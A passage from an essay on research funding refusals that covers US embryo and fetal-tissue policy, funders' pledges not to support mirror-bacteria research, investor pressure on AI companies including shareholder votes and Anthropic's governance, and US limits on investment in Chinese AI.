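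By refusing to pay, the government gave up some influence over how scientists do this research. Universities usually send privately funded embryo research through ethics committees, but the bioethicist Megan Allyse told Scientific American that no law requires it. The new funders may also want scientists to study different questions. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, suspects that the companies' real business is improving babies, but Tie denies that this is true of Origin.

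A separate rule has held back pregnancies from gene-edited embryos in the US by stopping the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments with such embryos. Tie hopes to persuade Congress to lift it, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). The rule comes closer to prevention than a refusal to fund does, but it applies only in one country. Preventive is reportedly looking at other jurisdictions (Business Standard, 2025), and the first gene-edited babies were born in China, where the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, went to prison for three years.

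### Fetal tissue

On 22 January 2026 the NIH stopped funding research that uses tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories and elsewhere (NIH, 2026). Scientists use such tissue to study HIV and cancer, among other things. Researchers can still use federal money to study tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths. *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* (Associated Press) reports that they can also keep using cell lines derived from fetal tissue years ago.

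NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said taxpayer-funded research must reflect the best science and "the values of the American people". NIH says researchers now have good alternatives, such as organoids (small pieces of lab-grown tissue that resemble organs). In its response to the decision, the International Society for Stem Cell Research says researchers can't yet use these alternatives to answer some questions. It also objects that NIH gave no warning to researchers whose projects were already under way.

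NIH funded only 77 projects with fetal tissue in 2024, and the number had been falling since 2019. The decline might mean that alternatives to fetal tissue work, but the first Trump administration also restricted this research in June 2019. The Biden administration didn't reverse those restrictions until April 2021, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*. Laboratories with other income may wait for the next reversal, while those without it may close, which could end their particular lines of work. It is too early to tell how many donors or states will fund the research instead, and there may be less enthusiasm than there was for embryonic stem cells in 2004.

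The day after the fetal tissue decision, NIH stopped accepting submissions to its registry of embryonic stem cell lines that federal grantees may use, according to *NIH prohibits use of federal funds for research involving human fetal tissue* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. While it lasts, the pause works as a new cut-off date like the one in 2001, although researchers can now choose from hundreds of approved lines.

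## Mirror life: funders agree not to pay for an organism nobody has made

In December 2024, 38 researchers urged that nobody make a mirror bacterium and asked funders not to pay for the work. Some of them had been working towards one themselves. Stem cell researchers, by contrast, looked for other funders when the US government limited its support.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists in nature, and nobody has made one.

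A mirror bacterium should work like any other bacterium internally, because all its parts would fit one another. But many of them wouldn't fit the molecules of other living things, and most defences against bacteria depend on such a fit. Immune cells use chiral receptors to detect bacteria, so they might not notice a mirror one. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. According to Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Hand changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps, in which immune cells must detect an invader and take hold of it. The viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not attack a mirror one, and most antibiotics would probably do little to it.

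A mirror bacterium would find less food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and experts think there would be enough of them for it to grow in people, animals and plants (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The 38 scientists wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. One of them, the plant scientist Jonathan Jones, told CNN that the risk of something bad happening was low but that the consequences would be awful (Hunt, 2024, *Scientists warn of 'unprecedented' risks of research into mirror life*).

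Much of this is inference from known biology, and some of it may be wrong. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) points out that parts of the immune system are less sensitive to handedness and might still respond. Sugar chains called glycans already occur in both forms, even in ordinary germs, and the immune system recognises both. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but Ireland considers the evidence about immunity less certain. Researchers could learn more without making a mirror organism, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules.

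### From a grant to a warning

Chemists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few biologists took the danger seriously, because making such an organism seemed far off. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

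NSF then gave $4 million to a project involving Neal Devaraj of UC San Diego and Farren Isaacs of Yale. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, they planned to make mirror DNA, RNA and proteins, predict how cells with mirror parts would behave, and assess the risks and rewards of mirror life. Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union also supported mirror biology.

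Another funder, Open Philanthropy, did much to bring about the warning. It also pays for AI safety research, and had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked.

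Through late 2023 and early 2024 a wider group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Glass joined, as did Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 NSF grant and became convinced that the danger was real. Before publishing, the group briefed the White House, NIH, NSF, the UN, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian funders. It reached the Chinese government only indirectly.

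Their article appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be allowed, and that funders make clear they won't support it, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*.

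In June 2025 nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met in Paris. According to the Institut Pasteur, which hosted the meeting, they concluded that nobody should create mirror life and stressed that funders could help by refusing to pay for it. More meetings followed in Manchester, Washington and, in September 2026, Singapore. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to work out rules, but none of these recommendations is binding.

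### Which funders have committed to what

The United States Government (2026) has made the strongest commitment. On 20 July it banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category that includes creating mirror organisms, according to a footnote. The ban applies to NSF, which funded the 2019 work.

The prohibition doesn't cover privately funded research, though a group of officials will look at ways to restrict that too. But a university that takes federal money for life sciences must tell its main federal funder every year about any research of the prohibited kind that others pay for. If it doesn't, it can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Some stem cell researchers got around Bush's limit by setting up a second laboratory with a private donor, but doing that here would be much riskier for the university. Agencies have until January 2027 to finish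 their detailed rules, and a suspension ordered in 2025 applies until they do.

Among private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has announced that it won't fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. It still supports work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness, and in 2025 it awarded $551,442 to a network of more than 100 scientists in that field, with Adamala as lead investigator (Sloan Foundation, 2025). Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs science funds for donors, published its own refusal to fund such research in November 2025. Ireland reports that several American funders have either refused to support research aimed at mirror life or told the synthetic biologists they fund to avoid enabling it.

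British funders have promised less. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, added mirror biology in October 2025 to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". Wellcome, a large medical charity, covers mirror life in its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, which requires researchers to assess the risks, justify any high-risk approach and accept oversight, but doesn't rule out funding the work. The policy also uses "mirror molecules" and "Mirror Life organisms" interchangeably, which is a problem because the dispute is about the difference between them.

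The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* listed nine large foundations and drug companies to watch, including Wellcome, the Gates Foundation, Novartis and Pfizer. At the time, the initiative knew of no major international funder outside government with a specific policy on mirror biology. Ornes and Ireland don't name any Chinese or German funder that has publicly refused to fund mirror life, although Ireland reports that scientists have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects.

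So the funders have mostly acted separately, though their decisions are similar. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by organisers of the Singapore meeting, confirms that there was still no binding global ban in autumn 2026.

### The Bio Funders Compact

Funders of biology do have a common text, but it is about how they review research and doesn't list anything they must refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched the *Bio Funders Compact* in June 2024. A funder that signs it makes five commitments:

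- to review biosafety and biosecurity before awarding a grant;
- to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice;
- to write a plan for carrying out the pledge;
- to put a named person or team in charge of it;
- to share what it learns about assessing and reducing risk with other funders.

The compact also suggests ways to do this. Funders could inspect laboratories, or write contracts that let them suspend a grant after a serious violation. They could also tell one another which research they have declined to fund. That would help with both substitution and the unilateralist's curse, because a second funder would know that the first had refused and could ask why before deciding.

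Signing is voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge. Foundations also pay for only a small part of biology research. NIH alone has a budget of more than $45 billion a year, while Wellcome, one of the world's richest foundations, planned to spend £16 billion over a decade. Drug companies spend far more than either. Even if every foundation signed, the pledge would not cover most biology funding unless governments and companies joined too.

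In *Risky Business*, NTI proposes using the compact to restrict funding for high-risk mirror biology and requiring a structured risk assessment with every proposal. This would bring the signatories, who have promised a review, closer to jointly refusing to fund such work. They would first have to agree on what counts as high-risk.

### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants work on mirror molecules to continue. Enzymes in the body can't easily break them down, so drugs made from them can last longer. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed (mirror-image) amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Few scientists defend making a mirror organism that can reproduce, so the dispute is over research that falls between making mirror molecules and making such an organism.

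The *Science* paper recommended stopping well short of a living cell, by preventing anyone from producing complete sets of mirror genes or proteins, according to indy100's *Mysterious 'mirror life' bacteria could take out everything on Earth, scientists warn*. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would then be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, disagrees. He thinks mirror ribosomes are a long way from a living organism and could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can. He also opposes a broad moratorium on early research.

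Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever went further. A funder can attach that condition to its own grant but can't impose it on whoever uses the results. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts the danger and puts mirror life at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, but he still wants people to study the risk.

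A workshop in Washington in October 2025 produced a proposal for the middle ground. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes "evidence gates", which are scientific milestones agreed in advance. When researchers reach one, they stop while a committee reassesses the risks and benefits and decides whether they may continue. This would let participants put off deciding how far research may eventually go. But the gates only work if someone notices that a laboratory has reached one, and the biosafety officers who would have to notice are often short of staff and money.

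The organisers also polled the workshop's roughly 125 participants, many of them biosafety officers. When asked whether research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms should be prohibited at this stage, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. Gillum and colleagues nevertheless report a consensus that efforts to create such organisms should not proceed. A person can oppose this work without wanting to ban it, but the poll suggests that agreement is much weaker among the participants than among the scientists who wrote the warning.

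Some participants worried that strict rules would drive research to places with looser ones. Gillum and colleagues cite Cambridge, Massachusetts, which regulated recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. The company Biogen built a pilot plant there because the rules were clear and consistent, and the city became a centre of biotechnology. The comparison is of limited use here because Cambridge's rules allowed the work companies wanted to do.

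Gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, is much harder to define than a mirror organism, which officials added to the July 2026 policy with only a six-word footnote. In 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, soon let some of the halted projects resume, and ended the pause in 2017. It ordered another suspension in 2025, and the July 2026 policy replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Officials used to rely on lists, but they now ask whether work on a biological agent could have any of seven outcomes, such as helping it spread or changing which species it infects, and whether the result could seriously harm society. Scientists often can't tell beforehand, so the policy also has a category of "potential" dangerous research that needs outside review. The American Society for Microbiology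 objects that categories this broad will hamper work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, likes the case-by-case review, because no list could cover everything biologists may try.

### Why refusal was easier here

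Hardly anyone could make a mirror bacterium soon. According to the technical report, making one within a decade would take a coordinated effort with a budget like that of the Human Genome Project, which cost roughly $3 billion, mostly from governments. Other estimates run to 30 years. Few foundations could pay for such an effort alone, so refusals by a handful of large funders would make it much harder to finance. A project of that size would also be hard to hide.

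Mirror bacteria also offer little profit. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in the organism as academic and identifies no beneficial use for it, since chemists can already make the mirror molecules that medicine needs. A funder therefore gives up very little by refusing, and leaves very little for a rival to gain by stepping in.

Most importantly, the researchers themselves stopped pursuing mirror life. In a statement published by Think Global Health, scientists say they know of nobody still aiming to create it. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologists who now want a ban say they seldom ask for one and generally defend the freedom to do curiosity-driven research. A donor who wanted a mirror bacterium would have trouble finding anyone to hire, unlike the donors who backed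 stem cell research.

But this also makes it hard to tell how much the funders have achieved by promising not to pay for mirror life, because as far as anyone knows, nobody was still asking them to.

### What would test it

The UN's advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. A lower cost would let more people try. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It isn't considered alive, but such work may unintentionally bring a mirror cell closer. Dario Amodei has argued that a powerful enough AI model could make one possible even sooner. The Harvard geneticist George Church thinks a mischievous enough person could already start from published work, a much more alarming view than most experts hold.

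A company hoping to profit from mirror organisms could pay for the work from its own revenue, so refusals by NSF and Sloan wouldn't affect it. A government that wanted a weapon wouldn't need outside funders either. Glass can imagine a drug company promising that its mirror organisms are safe because it will keep them contained, but he considers perfect containment a myth. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, says many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be enough, but many experts change their minds when she takes them through scenarios like these. One idea from RAND's work is to ban mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention.

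New evidence could also legitimately weaken the refusal, because the scientists made it conditional on the danger. If experiments showed that immune systems cope well with mirror molecules, some funders would probably want to reconsider while others would not.

Someone will probably apply for funding to build a mirror ribosome for making drugs before any of this happens. The applicant could truthfully say that the project isn't meant to create an organism. Sloan, Wellcome and a Chinese agency might each read the application differently, and the applicant would need only one of them to approve it.

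## Investors: pledges, requests and shareholder votes

The foundations that refused to fund a mirror bacterium gave up very little, since nobody expected to make money from one. An investor who refuses to fund AI research, however, may miss the chance to own part of one of the world's most valuable companies. Some investors have still tried to influence how AI companies behave, and one AI company has tried to influence where its investors put their money.

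### The 2023 commitments

In November 2023 the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments on AI for start-ups and the firms that fund them. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, founded the non-profit with two former executives of the payments company Stripe. Thirty-five investors signed the commitments, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Bain Capital and Mayfield, according to Axios. The US Department of Commerce had commented on the plan, and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, attended the launch.

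Signatories agreed to encourage start-ups to win support for responsible AI among their staff, be open about their systems, forecast risks and benefits, test their products for safety and keep improving them. They did not rule out any kind of research, so a firm could sign and then fund a company that planned to train the most capable model it could.

Some early descriptions made the commitments sound firmer. Confino (2023) wrote in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. The organisers' *Overview* promised an "accountability mechanism". But Responsible Innovation Labs doesn't appear to have published any record of who kept the commitments.

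The nearest thing to a check came a month later, when Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) examined 12 venture firms and start-up accelerators that were among the most active in generative AI. Only three mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology when they invest. General Catalyst was one of the 12, but most of the others had not been among the prominent signatories.

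Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the largest investors in AI, reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not", according to Government Technology. He had given his reasons a month earlier in an essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The newsletter Ben's Bites noted that other people online treated the signatories as a list of investors to avoid. Even a pledge this mild could lose a signatory some good deals, because a founder with several offers can choose the investor who asks the fewest questions.

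The number of signatories later passed 100, including some that were not venture funds, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. More recent efforts have tried to make the same questions a routine part of investing. In December 2025, Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute released a toolkit for examining a start-up's AI practices before investing. They also surveyed 56 venture investors, 73% of whom thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Investors who answer a survey on this subject may well be unusually keen on it.

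The same organisers have approached more than 80 "limited partners", the pension funds and other institutions whose money venture firms invest. Limited partners can influence a venture firm more than a pledge can, because they can refuse to invest in its next fund. Organisers who interviewed 26 of the largest limited partners found that none planned to do less responsible investing than two years before, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*.

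Nearly everyone involved argues that responsible companies will earn more. That argument gives investors a reason to prefer a well-tested product to a carelessly made one, but no reason to turn down a project that would be very profitable for its owners and dangerous for everybody else.

### OpenAI's request

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and asked the investors not to fund five other companies. *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) lists them as Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses. OpenAI made the request to hold back competitors, not for safety reasons. Still, it was closer to a joint refusal than the 2023 commitments were, because it specified which companies investors should not fund.

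It was not legally binding and did not cover existing investments. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said that investors may back rivals but can lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they do.

Several investors took that option. S&P Global (2024) lists nine participants in the round: Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Nvidia, Altimeter, Fidelity, MGX and SoftBank. At least four of them (Microsoft, Nvidia, Altimeter and MGX) now also own part of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) cites a PitchBook count of at least 95 investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the 95 may not have defied OpenAI, since some never took part in the 2024 round and others bought their shares from employees or earlier investors. No one can count the investors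 who complied, because a firm that quietly turns Anthropic down leaves no public record.

Venture firms used to voluntarily avoid backing direct competitors. In 2020 Sequoia Capital gave up its stake in Finix, a payments start-up, because it competed with Stripe, another Sequoia investment. Analytics India Magazine contrasts this with Sequoia's decision to invest in Anthropic while already holding shares in OpenAI and xAI. Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, yet it too planned to join Anthropic's next funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).

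The size of the funding rounds explains much of the change. Facebook raised only $2.4 billion before it went public in 2012. One venture firm, Accel, owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board, so Accel would have known secrets useful to a competitor and had a lot to lose if one succeeded. Anthropic has raised money from roughly 300 investors, most of whom have small stakes and no board seat. They don't learn much that OpenAI would need to protect, and owning shares in both companies insures them against picking the wrong one.

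OpenAI also couldn't easily punish investors that backed its rivals, because it needed a great deal more money and punishing them would have meant turning some away. Venture funding had doubled in a year, so Anthropic could replace any investor that stayed loyal to OpenAI. Exclusivity is more likely to work when money is scarce and one company is clearly the best investment.

Someone who wanted investors to avoid a company for safety reasons would be in a weaker position than OpenAI was, because OpenAI could offer investors a share in itself in return.

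### The vote at Alphabet

Shareholders in a publicly traded company can propose changes and vote on them at the annual meeting. In 2026 more than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed a proposal at Alphabet about governments' use of its cloud and AI services. They asked for a report on how gaps in the company's oversight could help governments with surveillance, censorship or targeting, and on how to reduce the risk. One of their examples was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

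Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, said it would vote for the proposal against the wishes of Alphabet's management. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the original coalition managed $1.15 trillion but held only $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares directly. That was about 0.05% of the company, which was worth about $4.4 trillion.

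The proposal got 6.01% of the vote on 5 June. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, mostly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B shares make up 6.9% of all shares but 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

That analysis also estimates how the other shareholders voted. The proposal received about 744 million of 12.37 billion votes. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes were cast against it, the remaining shareholders cast about 4.01 billion votes, and 18.5% of those supported it. The founders had enough votes to defeat the proposal, but it would have lost heavily even without their opposition.

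| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on customer data and government use | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

None of these proposals asked Alphabet to stop any research. Most shareholders rejected even a request for information, so a proposal to end a profitable line of research would presumably get less support. Such votes are also usually advisory in the US, so a board can ignore one that passes.

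A losing proposal can still have some effect. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. Investors who lose a vote can also turn out to have been right about the financial risk. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out.

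### Anthropic's founders and its trust

The share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing gives new shareholders even less say. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. The seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to vote that share. Since a majority decides, any four of the seven can defeat a shareholder proposal even if every other shareholder supports it.

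Public shareholders don't choose most of the directors either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% applies to electing the remaining directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The filing warns investors that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

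This has some advantages for anyone who wants research stopped. Shareholders who want quick profits are as powerless as those who are worried, so Anthropic could abandon a dangerous project without their permission. The trustees could replace most of the directors if the company pursued something they thought reckless. But this all depends on a few people's judgement, and the precedents are poor. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, which compares Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever given the guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One of the other two failed spectacularly, and the third, OpenAI, nearly fell apart in 2023 after its board dismissed Altman.

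### Selling shares and refusing new money

A shareholder who can't win a vote can sell their shares. Campaigners call this divestment when the reasons are moral or political. The buyer pays the seller, not the company, so the sale leaves the company with the same cash, staff and chips. The new shareholder probably cares less about the campaigners' objection than the old one did.

Divestment can hurt a company only indirectly, by lowering its share price. Suppose a share earns $5 a year and sells for $100, a return of 5%. If enough investors sell to push the price down to $98, the same $5 becomes a return of about 5.1%. The higher return attracts investors who don't share the sellers' objections, and their buying pushes the price back up. Even if the price stayed at $98, a company raising $10 billion would be unlikely to cancel a promising project because it had to issue about 102 million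 new shares instead of 100 million.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), by the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, similarly found that divestment changes companies' cost of capital too little to affect what they invest in. Their explanation depends on investors having close substitutes for the shares that others shun. Substitutes may be harder to find for AI shares, because large companies linked to AI now make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. Berk and van Binsbergen advise concerned investors to keep their shares and use their votes, but this advice is hard to follow at Alphabet or Anthropic.

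US public pension funds have large holdings of AI-related shares that they could sell. The Equable Institute, a pension research group, estimated that state and local funds held between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion of these shares on 30 June 2026, or 9 to 11% of their assets, as reported in UA.News' *Fundusze emerytalne mają do 706,6 mld dolarów w akcjach AI*. The largest holding was $47.3 billion of Nvidia.

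One of these funds, CalPERS, which pays the pensions of California's public employees, cut its Nvidia holding from about 76.4 million shares at the end of 2025 to 46.1 million by the end of June. No one has reported that the sale was a protest. Other investors bought the 30 million shares, and Nvidia's share price reached a record in October.

Some funds didn't set out to own so much AI. The Los Angeles County fund discovered in 2026 that between 8% and 19% of its money depended on AI, Randazzo recounts in *The many ways AI will reshape pensions*. Many pension funds hold index funds, which buy every company in a market roughly in proportion to its value. A group of state attorneys general therefore warned that pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI once it goes public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*.

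Refusing new money is different, because the company itself would have received it. This matters most when a company is young, has no revenue and knows few investors. Anthropic was once such a company. One of its investors has said that more than 20 venture firms turned it down, and that many dismissed it as a science project. It survived because people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, invested first. Many in that movement were already worried about dangerous AI, so some of the people most inclined to refuse a reckless AI company chose to fund Anthropic.

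Anthropic's stock-market sale in November 2026 gave investors another chance to withhold new money. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, wrote to three of the banks handling the sale, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan, asking them to postpone it, and urged pension funds to be cautious. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* mentions possible existential risks, but the group's case is based mainly on weak governance and the poor record of newly listed shares. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

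### Duties to clients, and owners of everything

Pension fund managers also have a legal reason not to refuse. US federal law requires managers of private-sector pension plans to act solely in the interest of members, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 means their financial interest. State and city funds come under state laws, which usually impose a similar duty. Some venture investors describe their obligations in similar terms. *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, from the cybersecurity investor Paladin Capital Group, refers to an obligation to ensure "the highest possible return" while keeping technology from adversaries and criminals.

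A manager can avoid AI shares because they look too expensive or because the fund already owns too many, and several large funds have done so. Britain's People's Pension, for example, cut American shares from 53% to about 49% of its main global share portfolio during 2026, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*. These funds say they are not worried about AI itself, so they could buy again if prices fell. A manager who gave up returns because an AI project might hurt strangers would be much easier to sue than one who avoided the shares for financial reasons.

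Norway's fund has more freedom because its rules have long let it exclude companies on ethical grounds. But in November 2025, parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest technology companies.

Fund managers can argue for caution on financial grounds without sacrificing their clients' interests. A very large fund owns a small part of nearly every listed company, so economists sometimes call it a "universal owner". If one company makes money by damaging the others, the fund loses money on its other shares.

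A hypothetical project would add $1 trillion to the value of an AI company now worth $2 trillion, but has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that halves the value of all shares worldwide, which total $100 trillion. Someone who owns 1% of the AI company and nothing else stands to gain $10 billion, against an expected loss of $0.5 billion. A fund that owns 1% of everything stands to gain the same $10 billion, but its expected loss is $25 billion, so it should want the project stopped on financial grounds alone.

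I think this argument is sound, but only if the fund believes the 5% estimate. A fund that puts the risk at 1% would expect to lose only $5 billion and should want the project to go ahead. AI might also raise profits at thousands of other companies, which a universal owner would share. The calculation treats human extinction as no worse than losing the whole portfolio, when it would be far worse.

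Even a fund that is convinced may not act, because it would pay for a campaign whose benefits every other fund shared. This is a collective action problem. Managers' incentives also discourage action, because clients usually judge managers against an index. A manager who avoids AI shares in a good year falls behind and may lose clients. In a disaster, the index and everybody's portfolio would fall together, so a manager who had held AI shares would look no worse than anyone else.

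Investors with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker version of the universal owner's incentive. If only one of the two companies slows down, it can expect to lose customers to the other. Someone who owns shares in both would lose less from this, and might not mind much if both slowed down together, provided Google and the Chinese companies did too. But at Anthropic, at least, the decision would rest with the founders and trustees.

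## US limits on money, people and chips for Chinese AI

An investor can withhold only its own money, but a government can forbid everyone under its laws to invest and can also restrict access to skilled people and equipment. The US government used all these powers against Chinese AI between 2022 and 2025. No government has made a larger attempt to decide who may do advanced AI work in another country.

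### Money

The US Treasury's rule on outbound investment took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under US law and to anyone in the United States (Dechert, *The Outbound Investment Net Widens*, 2026). They may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips or quantum technology, and they must notify the Treasury of some others.

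For AI, the restrictions depend on what a system is for and how much compute was used to train it. Americans may not invest in a company that develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. According to Mondaq's *At Long Last, Final Rule For Outbound Investment Regulations Published* (2024), they also may not invest in a company that trains a system with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23 operations, or for some other sensitive uses, they only have to report the investment. The rule doesn't cover investments in other AI systems.

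At typical efficiency, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations, and a hundred H100s could perform 10^23 in the same time. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, between those two figures. If compute were the only test, Americans could legally have invested in DeepSeek as long as they reported it.

The rule originally rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke, but in December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the COINS Act. Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* reports that the act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. The act also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, though sanctions already stop most American investment there.

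In October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations under the act that would abolish the compute thresholds, arguing that no single measure now separates advanced models from the rest. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), Americans could no longer make covered investments in any China-linked company that develops an AI system, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model would count as a developer.

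The proposal keeps an exception for publicly traded shares, so it would mostly affect private and venture investment, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The exception makes some sense if the aim is to cut off new money, because a company seldom receives any when investors trade its listed shares. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue final regulations, and the current rule applies until they take effect.

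Investors have filed only about 100 notifications since January 2025, roughly one a week. The Treasury has announced one penalty, of $200,000, for failing to report an investment of about $92,000.

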